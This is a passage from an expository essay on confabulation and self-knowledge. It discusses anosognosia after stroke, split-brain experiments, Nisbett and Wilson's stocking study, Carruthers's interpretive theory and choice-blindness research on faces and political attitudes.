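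A change within minutes is unlikely to be ordinary recovery. The lasting effect is harder to attribute to the video, since most patients regain awareness of their paralysis in the weeks after a stroke anyway. Patients may also learn which answer the examiner wants, but LM gave a reason for changing her mind.

ED's progress was slower. Besharati measured her unawareness on a ten-point scale, with ten the worst. At the first video session, 15 days after the stroke, her score for the arm fell from 8 to 4.5. Five days later it had returned to its earlier level. A second session brought it down to 1, and she cried and said that she couldn't move her arm. The next day it was 5, although she remembered the session and how she had felt. By day 41 it was 0, without further sessions on the arm.

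Her belief about her leg had not changed. She still said that she could walk, so Besharati added film of her leg. Her score for the leg fell to 4, rose to 6 the next day and fell to 4 again after another viewing. After the first leg session, Besharati asked whether she could get out of bed without help, and she replied, "No I can't, yet I think I can." By day 58, after one more session, she showed awareness of both paralyses in a standard interview. The videos probably caused the sudden drops, but ordinary recovery may account for much of the final result.

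Besharati also treated a younger man 89 days after his stroke, by which time recovery without treatment is less likely. His awareness improved after a single session of watching videos of himself and another paralysed patient. Allum, Whittaker and Green (2025), in *Knowing and not knowing*, also used videos to treat DT, a man in his fifties with persistent anosognosia after a large haemorrhage. The effect was dramatic, but his denial later returned.

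Kim and colleagues found only nine studies of treatments published since 2006, none with more than eight patients. They conclude that watching oneself on video and training based on one's own errors produce more lasting improvements than treatments designed for neglect. The ranking is plausible, but it rests mostly on single cases, including DT, who relapsed.

### Why a view from outside might succeed

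LM had failed to move her arm many times before she saw the film. Fotopoulou and the other researchers suggested two reasons why the film changed LM's mind when those failures had not. She saw herself from outside, as she would see another person, and she was not trying to move while she watched. In predictive terms, trying to move produces a strong expectation of movement, which may outweigh what the patient sees. A patient watching a film later has no such expectation.

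Some evidence suggests that the outside perspective helps on its own. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* (Moro, 2022) reports experiments on 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 without. Those with anosognosia were more aware of their own paralysis when asked about it from another person's perspective than from their own. This is a little surprising, because Besharati and colleagues had found that such patients do poorly on tasks that require taking someone else's point of view. The two findings are compatible if patients can use an outside view when somebody supplies it but rarely adopt one themselves.

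ED's film also showed her left arm on her better side, the right. It was shot from the front, so the arm appeared on the right of the screen, and Besharati put the screen to the right of her midline. Given what Kirsch and colleagues found, this might have helped. It can't be enough by itself, because patients usually still deny the paralysis when an examiner moves the arm into their right field of view.

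A film can also show a patient claiming to move her arm while it lies still. The maze agent treated its own statements as evidence that they were true, but a patient who watches such a film has evidence that she judges her own body poorly. If ED had concluded this about herself, she should also have begun to doubt what she said about her leg, but she didn't.

No study has separated these explanations. Researchers could film patients from their own viewpoint, flip the picture so that the left arm appears on the left, or cut the sound, and see which change removes the effect.

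Direct experience can also help. Kim and colleagues describe a pilot study in which four patients, all long after their strokes, attempted actions, failed, and analysed the errors, and their awareness improved. Perhaps patients in everyday life lack someone to go through the failure with them before they blame tiredness or the chair.

### Comparators, motives and second factors

The main alternative to the predictive account comes from research on movement. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also predicts the resulting sensations, and a comparator checks this prediction against sensory feedback. If the comparator fails, the patient may experience the movement she intended as if it had happened.

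*The 'healthy side' of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2008 experiment that supports this idea. Patients looked at a realistic false hand in place of their own. Those with anosognosia tended to report that the motionless hand had moved when the experimenter had told them to move it, but not when they expected the experimenter to move it, so they could see well enough to detect a still hand. Besharati and colleagues describe another experiment, in which three blindfolded patients drew lines with the right hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed left. The lines became more oval, which suggests that these patients do intend to move.

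A failed comparator could explain why the woman said she had moved her arm while Besharati wasn't paying attention. It doesn't explain why most of Kirsch and colleagues' patients knew they had failed and still predicted success on the left. Fotopoulou replies that the comparator theory describes the right kind of conflict but confines it to movement. On the predictive account, an expectation can also outweigh the evidence at higher levels, where beliefs are about what a person can do in general.

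An older theory holds that patients deny their paralysis to protect themselves from distress. LM and ED were miserable once they understood, which makes this plausible. But if denial were only a defence, upsetting patients should strengthen it. In an experiment with a small group, Besharati found that awareness instead improved after the experimenter induced a negative emotion, but not after a positive one. Fotopoulou's account can accommodate this if emotion makes errors seem more important and so gives them more weight.

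Two-factor theories of delusion explain separately why a false belief arises and why the patient doesn't reject it. Davies, Davies and Coltheart applied this approach to anosognosia in 2005. The first factor keeps the patient from noticing the paralysis, and it might be lost sensation, neglect or a failed comparator. The second is damage to the ability to evaluate beliefs. These factors resemble Langdon's knowledge error and checking error. The approach also explains why many people with neglect or numb limbs know that they are paralysed, since they have only the first factor.

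Fotopoulou objects that such theories simply add up separate faults. On the predictive account, weak errors and rigid beliefs affect the same balance, so one severe fault might be enough, and patients need not all share any one deficit. This fits the variety of patients better, but it makes the account difficult to refute, because some combination of the five possible disruptions can match almost any patient. Two-factor theory is easier to refute, because a patient with lasting anosognosia who evaluated beliefs normally would count against it.

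The evidence is mixed on whether patients with anosognosia have a general problem revising beliefs. Kirsch and colleagues cite a study by Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier in which these patients were overconfident and inflexible in a verbal task, which suggests that they do. But some patients deny only the paralysis and accept all the other effects of their stroke, and ED came to understand that her arm was paralysed while insisting that she could walk. A general failure to evaluate beliefs should have affected her beliefs about both her arm and her leg.

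## Split-brain patients, ordinary choices and access to one's own reasons

Patients who deny their paralysis have ample evidence of it but make little use of it. In split-brain patients, surgery has cut the main route by which evidence from one half of the brain reaches the half that produces speech. An experimenter can therefore control what information about the cause of an action reaches that half.

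P.S., a right-handed boy with severe epilepsy, had surgery in January 1976 to stop seizures spreading between the two hemispheres of his brain. Surgeons cut his corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins them. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga describe how they tested him afterwards in *A Divided Mind* (1977). He sat about a metre from a screen and looked at a dot in the centre. A projector flashed a word or picture to one side of the dot for 100 to 150 milliseconds, too briefly for his eyes to move to it. Anything left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, and anything right of it goes to the left hemisphere, which controls the right hand and, in P.S. as in most people, speech.

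### A claw, a snow scene and a shovel

In their best-known test, Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a picture of a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. Asked to pick related pictures from a set of cards, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed", in Gazzaniga's wording on a Planetary Society website.

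Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* adds that both hemispheres could see all the cards. The speaking hemisphere could presumably also see where the left hand was pointing, so it lacked only one piece of information.

| | Claw | Snow scene | Cards and pointing hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hemisphere (speaks) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right hemisphere (moves the left hand) | No | Yes | Yes |
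| Experimenter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dirty chicken shed is a sensible guess at what connects a claw, a chicken and a shovel. The experimenter knew it was wrong because he had chosen the pictures. The hemisphere that moved the left hand had seen snow, which people clear with shovels, and had not seen the claw.

A single match could still be luck. A stronger test is to change one picture at a time, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. If replacing the snow scene changes which card the left hand picks, and replacing the claw does not, then the snow scene caused the choice. P.S. is also unlikely to have known about the snow and not mentioned it. In tests with words, LeDoux and colleagues found that he could never name what they had flashed to his right hemisphere.

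### The interpreter

Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which explains a person's actions whether or not it has access to their causes. In the BrainFacts interview *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*, he describes it as a capacity to make everything a person does seem part of one story. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* adds that the interpreter depends on inferential reasoning as well as language.

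*Creative brains* goes further and describes a system that cannot tolerate uncertainty and has to make connections. Another patient, Joe, is a counterexample. *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection* (Fiala and Nichols, 2009) describes footage in which Joe's right hemisphere sees a saw and his left hemisphere sees a hammer. His left hand draws a saw. Joe says he saw a hammer, and when Gazzaniga asks why he drew the saw, he answers "I dunno." He could easily have explained the drawing by saying that carpenters use both tools. *Split-Brain* (De Haan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Joe also drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and that his comments showed no insight into why.

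The interpreter may not be a separate mechanism either. Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent invented a journey using the same inference that it used to explain a real one. The left hemisphere may supply the explanations in these experiments simply because only it can answer aloud. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* instead argues that the left hemisphere specialises in reducing uncertainty and the right in resolving inconsistencies.

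P.S. was well suited to testing whether explaining is the left hemisphere's speciality, because his right hemisphere could spell answers with Scrabble letters. When asked what job he would pick, it spelled "automobile race", whereas P.S. said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and colleagues asked the right hemisphere about his likes, mood and plans, but not about why a hand had moved. If the right hemisphere had seen the right hand pointing to the chicken and spelled out a reason involving snow, explaining would not be the left hemisphere's speciality.

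The theory also rests on few people. According to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*, a dozen or so patients took part in countless studies. Myers (1984) considers such patients reasonably representative of normal brains, but lists the usual worries about individual differences and the effects of long-term epilepsy. P.S. was about two when he began having seizures, which started in his left hemisphere, and his right hemisphere had more language than that of any earlier split-brain patient. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed what is possible in a brain, not what is typical. The same caution applies to his answer about the shovel, but one case is enough to show that a person can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

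### One agent or two

The textbook account, in which each hemisphere sees its own half of the world and only the left can talk about what it sees, does not hold for every patient. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As expected, neither could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both knew when something had appeared anywhere in their field of view and could identify it much better than chance, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. An Oxford University Press blog post (2017) presents their interpretation, that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent who controls the whole body but cannot combine information from the two sides.

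If P.S. had been like these patients, he should have been able to say that he had seen snow. Some of Gazzaniga's own examples don't fit a clean division between the hemispheres. He once flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. The left hemisphere controls that hand but had not seen the word "smile", so either the information crossed over or the right hemisphere helped guide the hand.

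Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think cross-cueing could explain what Pinto and colleagues found. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere does something that the other can notice, such as moving the eyes or tracing a shape with a finger. The shovel test involved a crude version of this. The left hand's choice gave the speaking hemisphere a clue to what the other had seen, though P.S. drew the wrong conclusion from it.

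Time since surgery may also matter. An article in Discover notes that both of Pinto and colleagues' patients had their operations decades earlier. Their brains may have developed other ways to share information. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* lists such compensation among the standard effects of the surgery. LeDoux and colleagues tested P.S. within about sixteen months of his surgery, so he had less time to compensate.

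A small remnant of the callosum may also be enough to keep the hemispheres working together. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found normal coordination between the hemispheres in a patient with only about a centimetre of the callosum left. This can't explain Pinto and colleagues' results if their patients' cuts were complete, but it is a reason to check a patient's scans before assuming what the speaking hemisphere could know.

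The dispute affects how we should interpret P.S.'s answer. If he had two separate minds, one was explaining what the other had done, much as we explain a stranger's behaviour. If he was a single agent, he acted for a reason he couldn't report, and people with intact brains may do that too.

### Four pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people often lack access to the causes of their choices. Bortolotti's story about the shoppers comes from one of their experiments. They laid out the four identical pairs in a shop and asked 52 people which was best, and then why. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices.

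Keeling reports that people explained their choices by citing features such as the "knit, sheerness, and weave". None mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the experimenters asked directly.

The percentages correspond to about 6, 9, 16 and 21 people. If position had no effect, we would expect 13 for each pair, and chance would produce differences at least this large only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The position effect is probably real, though the sample is small.

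Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by consulting a theory about what normally causes them. Shoppers know that sheerness is a normal reason to like stockings and that position is not, so they cite sheerness. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, summarise the result as people depending on shared theories of what causes behaviour, when the actual causes are different. P.S. lacked access to the cause because of his surgery. Nothing had cut off the shoppers' access in this way, but on Nisbett and Wilson's account, the influence of position was never available for them to report.

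Critics have disputed almost every part of this reasoning. One problem is that experimenters can detect the effect only by comparing many people. If position had no effect, about 13 of the 21 people who chose the right-hand pair would have chosen it anyway, so position may have changed the choices of only eight. The other 13 may have been correct to deny its influence. In a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Smith and Miller (1978) made the related objection that participants who experience only one condition can't observe the difference that the experimenter calls the cause.

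Position may also have affected the choice only indirectly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the latest pair unless it seemed worse. Position would then matter only because it determines which pair comes last, so someone who denies choosing by position is right in a sense. Bortolotti's Sylvia, who did see the last pair as brighter, would also be right about her reason.

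The wording of the question may lead people to guess. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal reports as data* (1980) that people report their thoughts most reliably during or just after having them, and when asked what went through their minds. People asked "Why did you choose that pair?" are being asked for a cause, and those who remember no deliberation can only give a plausible one.

These criticisms weaken the claim that people are generally blind to the causes of their behaviour, but they do less to defend the answers people gave. The pairs had the same knit and weave, so anyone who said they chose a pair for its better knit had at best imagined the difference. The desire to impress the interviewer can't fully explain such answers either. Keeling cites experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people gave themselves mistaken reasons for their attitudes even after the experimenters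 promised that nobody would read what they wrote.

### Reporting what mattered in a choice

A choice between identical stockings is a poor test of self-knowledge, because there is no good reason to report. Someone choosing a flat has real differences to weigh. Suppose she rates each flat by

value = −*a* × (monthly rent in hundreds of pounds) − *b* × (commute in minutes)

and takes the one with the higher value. If she is indifferent between saving £100 a month and saving 20 minutes on the commute, *a* is 20 times *b*. A researcher can estimate this ratio from a long series of her choices, then ask her how much each factor mattered. If she says that she cares mostly about rent, but repeatedly pays £300 more to save ten minutes, her report is wrong.

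Morris and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* and found people's reports to be fairly accurate on the whole. That is hard to explain if people rely only on shared theories. A person might learn from a shared theory that rent matters more than the commute, but not that she is unusually willing to pay for a short commute. If people's reports follow their individual weights, people must have access to some information about their own choices.

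This is more compatible with the stockings result than it seems. People look at and think about rent and commuting time while choosing a flat, but few think about which end of a table a pair of stockings is on. It would make sense for people to report the influence of what they attended to much better than that of what they didn't.

People who accurately report what drove their choices may still have inferred it from their own behaviour. Someone could notice that she keeps picking flats near her office and conclude that she cares about the commute. To test for this, researchers can show an observer the same choices and ask for the same report. If the observer is as accurate as the chooser, watching the behaviour is enough to produce a report that accurate. If the chooser is more accurate, she has extra evidence, which might be direct access to the weights behind her choices or only memories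 of feeling annoyed by longer journeys.

### Whether we infer our own reasons

These experiments bear on Parr and Pezzulo's claim that insight is constrained confabulation. The case for it has four steps:

1. We infer other people's reasons for acting.
2. We infer our own reasons by the same means.
3. An inference that no data constrain is a confabulation.
4. Insight is therefore confabulation that data constrain.

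Few people would dispute that we infer other people's reasons. We can also ask them, but then the problem becomes how they know.

Parr and Pezzulo cite the philosopher Peter Carruthers for the claim that we infer our own reasons. According to his interpretive theory, we work out our own attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and decisions, from our circumstances, our behaviour and other things that pass through our minds, including mental images and inner speech. We do this with the same abilities that we use to understand other people, not with a special faculty for detecting our own attitudes. We usually do better with ourselves because we have more evidence.

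Fiala and Nichols reconstruct Carruthers's main argument as follows. We seem to know our own thoughts directly, but have to work out what others think. Carruthers says that people who confabulate have the same impression of knowing directly, although they are certainly interpreting. The impression therefore doesn't show whether we have direct access to our thoughts or interpret them. Without other evidence for direct access, the simpler explanation is that we use a single process, interpretation, for both ourselves and others.

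Even if this argument works, the stocking experiment supports only part of Carruthers's theory. Bortolotti points out that people who confabulate a reason may still know the attitude they are explaining. The woman who chose the right-hand pair knew that she preferred it and was wrong only about why. She might have had direct access to her preference but not to its cause. Parr and Pezzulo don't need the whole theory, since their claim concerns only the causes of behaviour.

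Keeling raises a harder problem for the view that we use the same inference for ourselves and others, which is that people explain themselves differently from how they explain others. In a study by Malle and colleagues, people described a conflict with a partner, friend or parent and explained their own behaviour in it. Other participants explained the same behaviour. The people who had been in the conflict gave more reasons for acting, while the observers gave more background causes, such as character.

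People also see bias more readily in others. Pronin and colleagues gave pairs of people a "social intelligence" test and told one member of each pair that they had scored above average and the other that they had scored below. Those told they had scored above average had a higher opinion of the test. After learning that people tend to judge tests in this self-serving way, participants were still more likely to suspect this bias in their partner than in themselves.

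Carruthers and others could reply that we have extra evidence about ourselves, and some of it misleads us. Someone who remembers thinking about the quality of the test may conclude that her opinion came from those thoughts. But Pronin and Kugler later gave some participants an account of their partner's thoughts, and this hardly changed how biased they judged the partner to be. Keeling takes this to show that extra evidence doesn't explain the difference.

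People may just be giving the same evidence different weights. I can read your written thoughts and still trust them less than you do, just as Kirsch and colleagues' patients seemed to learn less from failures on their left. The same inference can give different answers if one person assigns a thought high precision and another assigns it low precision. This saves the theory but weakens the claim of "the same means", because it allows a systematic difference in how we treat our own minds.

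### How sure confabulators are

Fiala and Nichols question whether confabulators have the impression of simply knowing why they acted. They say that nobody had asked people in these experiments whether they were introspecting or interpreting, and many of the answers are hesitant. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, a pill led people to tolerate more electric shock than usual. When the experimenter asked one of them why he had taken so much, his explanation began, "Gee, I don't really know". In another experiment, a typical answer was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down". Thalia Wheatley, who studies hypnosis, told Fiala and Nichols that people who act on a hypnotic suggestion usually begin by saying that they don't know why, although they often go on to confabulate.

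People usually report their current thoughts quickly and confidently, so Fiala and Nichols suggest that a different mechanism may be involved. They admit that their evidence is anecdotal and call for controlled studies. In other cases, however, people were confident in their confabulations. Moll's hypnotised man was proud of his idea about the flower-pot, and Schnider's psychiatrist was so sure of her job that she kept leaving therapy for it.

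The man in the hallway and the agent that clearly remembered its journey both used Bayes' rule, and the man was less certain because he had less evidence. So if confabulators are usually less sure, we should expect that from a single mechanism and don't need a second one to explain it.

This reply would weaken Carruthers's own argument, which needed confabulation and ordinary self-knowledge to feel the same, so that the feeling of directness would not be evidence of direct access. If they feel different, a single process could still produce both, but he has lost a reason to believe that it does. Fiala and Nichols's objection is therefore a good one against his argument, though it does little to show that his conclusion is false.

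Hesitant answers may not count as confabulation, because Hirstein's definition requires the speaker to believe the claim with confidence. Someone who says "I guess maybe you turned the shock down" is openly guessing. If many of the famous examples are like this, healthy people may confabulate less often than the literature suggests, and some of their apparent confidence may come from how researchers retell their answers.

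### What the data have to constrain

The claim that an inference without data is a confabulation seems obvious for the maze agent, which had made no moves. It is less obvious for P.S., who had the claw, the cards and his own pointing hand as data, and whose explanation fitted all of them. But he had no information about the snow scene, so the relevant data are those that depend on the actual cause.

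We can measure this dependence with a hypothetical example. Suppose that P.S.'s right hemisphere sees a snow scene on half the trials and a vegetable garden on the other half, that both pictures lead his left hand to choose the shovel, and that his left hemisphere always sees the claw. He gives the chicken-shed answer every time, so his answers provide 0 bits of information about which picture caused his choice. Now suppose that a woman with an intact corpus callosum correctly names the picture that caused her choice on 95 per cent of trials. Although both people fit their explanations to plenty of data, hers depend on the cause and provide 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

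This gives Parr and Pezzulo a reply to the charge that they use "confabulation" too broadly. Fiala and Nichols distinguish three things the word might mean for a theory like Carruthers's: every self-attribution that comes from interpretation, only the false ones, or only some of the false ones. They doubt that he means the first, because it would count anyone who carefully works out what she must have been thinking last Tuesday as a confabulator. Parr and Pezzulo seem to use the word in this broadest sense, in which case calling P.S.'s answer a confabulation doesn't distinguish it from any other self-explanation.

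They would reply that the word "constrained" marks the contrast. They model the phrase on the idea of perception as constrained hallucination, which is meant to emphasize how much the brain contributes to what we see. On this view, the explanation from the woman with 0.71 bits is highly constrained, and P.S.'s explanation is not constrained at all, at least with respect to the cause. A scale like this is more informative than a division between knowing and making things up, because most self-explanations probably fall somewhere in the middle.

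The premises support the conclusion that we reach true and false accounts of our reasons by the same process, and can't tell whether an account is true just by noticing that we have reached it. As with the maze agent, insight and confabulation are both inferences, but that doesn't make one a type of the other.

Even that conclusion may not extend to every clinical case. In *Confabulation, explanation, and the pursuit of resonant meaning*, Stammers describes a dispute about confabulation in people with dementia. Max Coltheart thinks that clinical and everyday confabulation both come from a drive to find causes. Others think that people with dementia may be telling stories that matter to them socially, without trying to identify a cause. If so, a model of failed causal inference is wrong for those stories, however well it fits P.S.

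### The self-studying brain

The argument resurfaced in 2025 in a debate about whether a brain can study itself. In *The paradox of the self-studying brain*, Battaglia, Servajean and Friston (2025) start from the fact that we learn about other people's brains by perceiving them and their behaviour, but can also use introspection to learn about our own. They argue that the two kinds of evidence support different versions of the same hypothesis. "You are conscious" can mean that you carry out certain functions, or that there is something it is like to be you. Brain scans can support only the first version, and introspection only the second. This is paradoxical, they say, because if both are versions of the same hypothesis, evidence for one should count as evidence for the other.

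They also quote Fields and colleagues' conclusion that a system cannot, in general, test its own self-model. A person can't hear the cells in her auditory cortex firing, for example, and a yardstick can't measure its own length.

Parr and Manohar responded with their commentary, "Constrained confabulation", and Battaglia and colleagues answered the published comments later that year. The title suggests a way to resolve the paradox, if we apply the idea as Parr and Pezzulo stated it. Introspection would be one more inference, rather than a separate source of evidence with its own kind of hypothesis, and it could draw on memories, feelings, overheard words and other people's observations alike. Outside evidence could then count for or against an introspective report in the ordinary way.

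This seems right about people's reasons for their choices. Gazzaniga knew what he had flashed on the screen, and that perceptual evidence refuted P.S.'s account of himself. Outside evidence also changed LM's mind about her paralysis when she watched the video of herself. Consciousness is more difficult, because no experimenter can control whether an experience is present the way Gazzaniga controlled the snow scene. Showing that people infer why they chose a shovel doesn't show that they infer that they are having an experience at all.

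Fields and colleagues' limit also applies to P.S. in practice. He couldn't have discovered on his own that his answer was wrong, because every check available to his speaking hemisphere used the same incomplete information. An experimenter could have helped by moving the snow scene to the right of the dot and telling him that his other hemisphere had seen it. With this evidence of the actual cause, he could have made his account truer by giving up the chicken shed explanation. Adding that the shed was covered in snow would only have made the account more consistent.

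## Choice blindness and the lasting effect of invented reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment couldn't show which shoppers had given a false reason. According to Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), researchers at Lund University in Sweden wanted a method that could, and took one from card magic. They let people choose between two things, secretly gave them the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Their answer can't be the real reason they chose it, because they didn't. People often miss the switch, and the researchers named this effect choice blindness.

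Researchers can also use the method to test whether people who defend a choice they never made come to prefer it, much as the maze agent became more confident of a claim after stating it.

### A switched photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and, for some pairs, asked people why they had made their choice. In three trials, each photograph had a copy of the other face hidden behind it. The experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so people picked up the face they had rejected about two seconds after last seeing the one they had chosen.

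Participants noticed the switch at once in 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13 per cent. Afterwards an interviewer asked them increasingly specific questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed pick out the switched photographs. Counting every kind of detection, participants caught at most 26 per cent of the switches. They caught more when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Before revealing the trick, the interviewer asked whether they would notice such a switch in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would.

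Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations given after a switch as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people cited a feature found only in the face they hadn't chosen, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, and one praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The original choice had therefore left a trace that could still influence what at least some people said.

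Invented explanations sound the same as ordinary ones, so fluency and confidence are poor signs that an account is faithful. The similarity doesn't show how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because after a real choice the photograph and the memory agree, and a listener can't tell which of them the speaker is using.

Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, counts at least 60 studies that replicated choice blindness, using materials from jam and tea to moral principles and investments. Vogel belonged to the Lund group, and a count of replications leaves out failed attempts. But one of Vogel's own experiments is hard to explain by politeness. In it, 200 people chose between faces online. Half knew that the program would sometimes show them the wrong face and were asked to catch it. They still missed 24 per cent of the switches, compared with 58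 per cent for the other half.

Vogel also scanned the brains of 57 people as they silently explained their choices. Regions used to understand other people and regions involved in monitoring memory were more active when participants explained a switched choice without noticing the switch than when they explained a real choice. All the extra activity was in the right hemisphere. This fits poorly with Gazzaniga's theory of a left-hemisphere interpreter, but these regions serve many purposes, and an unfamiliar mismatch may take more work to explain.

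### Political answers on the wrong side

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried the method on political views, which people might be expected to hold more firmly than a preference between two strangers' faces. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University used a tablet to rate 12 proposals about Swedish policy, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. For each proposal, they marked a line from complete disagreement to complete agreement and rated how certain they were.

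The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85 on a scale of 100. Everyone read each proposal aloud and said where their mark was and whether it meant they agreed. One group only acknowledged their answers in this way. The other group also explained them, while the experimenter avoided discussion. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

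A few minutes later, both groups rated the same proposals again on paper, mixed with new ones. They did so once more about a week later, and the researchers told them about the switch only after that.

People corrected 134 of the 277 moved answers, or 48.4 per cent. About a third of the people corrected neither of their two moved answers. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people, who corrected 234 of 464 moved answers, or 50.4 per cent.

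The false answers that people accepted changed what they said next. Strandberg and colleagues fitted one statistical model to both experiments. Adding up its coefficients gives the average shift towards the false answer, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What happened to the moved answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after about a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and only acknowledged | 19.6 | 10.5 |
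| Accepted and explained | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected, in the group that only acknowledged | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected, in the group that explained | 3.9 | 1.7 |

For accepted answers, explaining the answer added 9.6 points to the immediate shift in the first experiment (P = 0.004) and 10.5 points in the second (P = 0.029). The combined estimate is 9.8 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 3.4 to 16.1. The extra shift was still about 10 points a week later, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out some fading.

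Minutes after accepting a false answer, people gave a rating on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original one 73 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. After a week, the figures were 41 and 47 per cent. Ratings crossed the midpoint only 11 to 17 per cent of the time for answers the tablet had not changed. By contrast, an earlier study with faces, by Taya and colleagues, had found a change in preference that was gone within a week.

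Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people combine their memory of their attitude with the answer on the screen. The formula for the patient with the gloves describes such a compromise. If someone's original answer was 75 and the tablet shows 25, the average shift after only acknowledging the displayed answer would bring her next answer to about 55, which gives the screen a weight of 0.39. The average shift after explaining it would bring her next answer to about 45, a weight of 0.61. After a week, her answer would be about 65 if she had only acknowledged it and about 55 if she had explained it, so on average both would be back on the original side of the scale.

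### Who noticed the switch

In the first experiment, people were most likely to correct answers that were both extreme and confidently held. In the second, extremity and confidence each predicted correction separately. So did scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers to three short problems. Left-leaning participants also corrected more, which Strandberg and colleagues attribute to the sample having more people on the far left than on the far right. Involvement in politics made no difference.

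*Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019) leaves the role of analytical thinking less certain. Its 118 participants corrected 58.4 per cent of moved answers. Only the extremity of the attitude predicted which answers they corrected, while enjoyment of demanding thought and preference for consistency did not. The two findings may both be right, because enjoying demanding thought is different from being good at it.

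Confidence predicted who would notice the switch but not how far attitudes moved. This is a problem for the idea of a weighted compromise, which implies that more confident attitudes should move less. Perhaps people can be sure what they think of a policy and still remember only vaguely where they marked their answer.

### How much explaining adds

The tablet chose at random which answers to move, so the moved answers can be fairly compared with the rest. In both experiments, the attitudes people reported minutes later had shifted about 12 or 13 points more on the moved answers than on the others, even with the corrected answers included. A false record of someone's attitude therefore changes the attitude they report later.

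The evidence that explaining adds to this change is weaker, because it comes only from accepted answers, and people chose which answers to accept. Those who had to explain corrected 53 per cent of moved answers in the first experiment and 56 per cent in the second, compared with 44 and 46 per cent for those who only acknowledged them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction. If explaining helps people with firm views notice the switch, the accepted answers will come from people with weaker views, which may be easier to change.

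We can avoid this problem by comparing the groups on all the moved answers, whether or not people accepted them. Explaining then adds only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither result is significant (P = 0.23 and P = 0.085). This could be because explaining has opposite effects, helping some people catch the error and moving the rest further towards it, or because it has little effect on anyone's attitude.

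In the second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues timed how long people spent giving their reasons, and the times ranged from 36 to 255 seconds. Among accepted answers, this time had no detectable relation to the change in attitude (P = 0.81). Among corrected answers, people who took longer moved further towards the false answer (P = 0.003). Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that some of these people began to argue for the false position before they backtracked, and think that these few arguments shifted their attitudes. But people who are unsure of their views might also take longer to press the button and be more likely to change their attitudes afterwards.

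### Belief, arguments and one's own voice

Explaining a false answer could change someone's attitude for at least three reasons: she believes the answer was hers, she thinks of arguments for it, and she hears herself defend it. The experiments by Strandberg and colleagues can't fully separate these causes. Even participants who only acknowledged their answers said aloud that they agreed or disagreed, so they too had self-generated evidence. Those who explained their answers both produced more arguments and spoke more.

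In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues had some participants explain changed answers without the false belief that the answers were their own. After filling in questionnaires, 145 students explained answers to three items on experiential avoidance, the tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when these may be useful. One group explained their real answers. A second explained answers that the researchers had secretly changed to show less avoidance, and 80 per cent of this group did not notice any change. A third explained similarly changed answers but knew that these were hypothetical.

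A week later, both groups with changed answers reported less avoidance on those three items. The researchers found no large difference between the two groups, so people can apparently shift their beliefs by defending a position they know isn't theirs. The change didn't spread to other items on the same scale, or to life satisfaction or depression.

Olson and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one that depends on believing the answer is one's own and another that comes from explaining it. Their results better support the second. If the false belief adds something, the group that held it should have changed more, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of about 50 people. The students who knew the answers were hypothetical may also have guessed which way the researchers hoped they would move. To measure what belief adds by itself, an experimenter would need people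 who see a false answer and accept it without saying anything.

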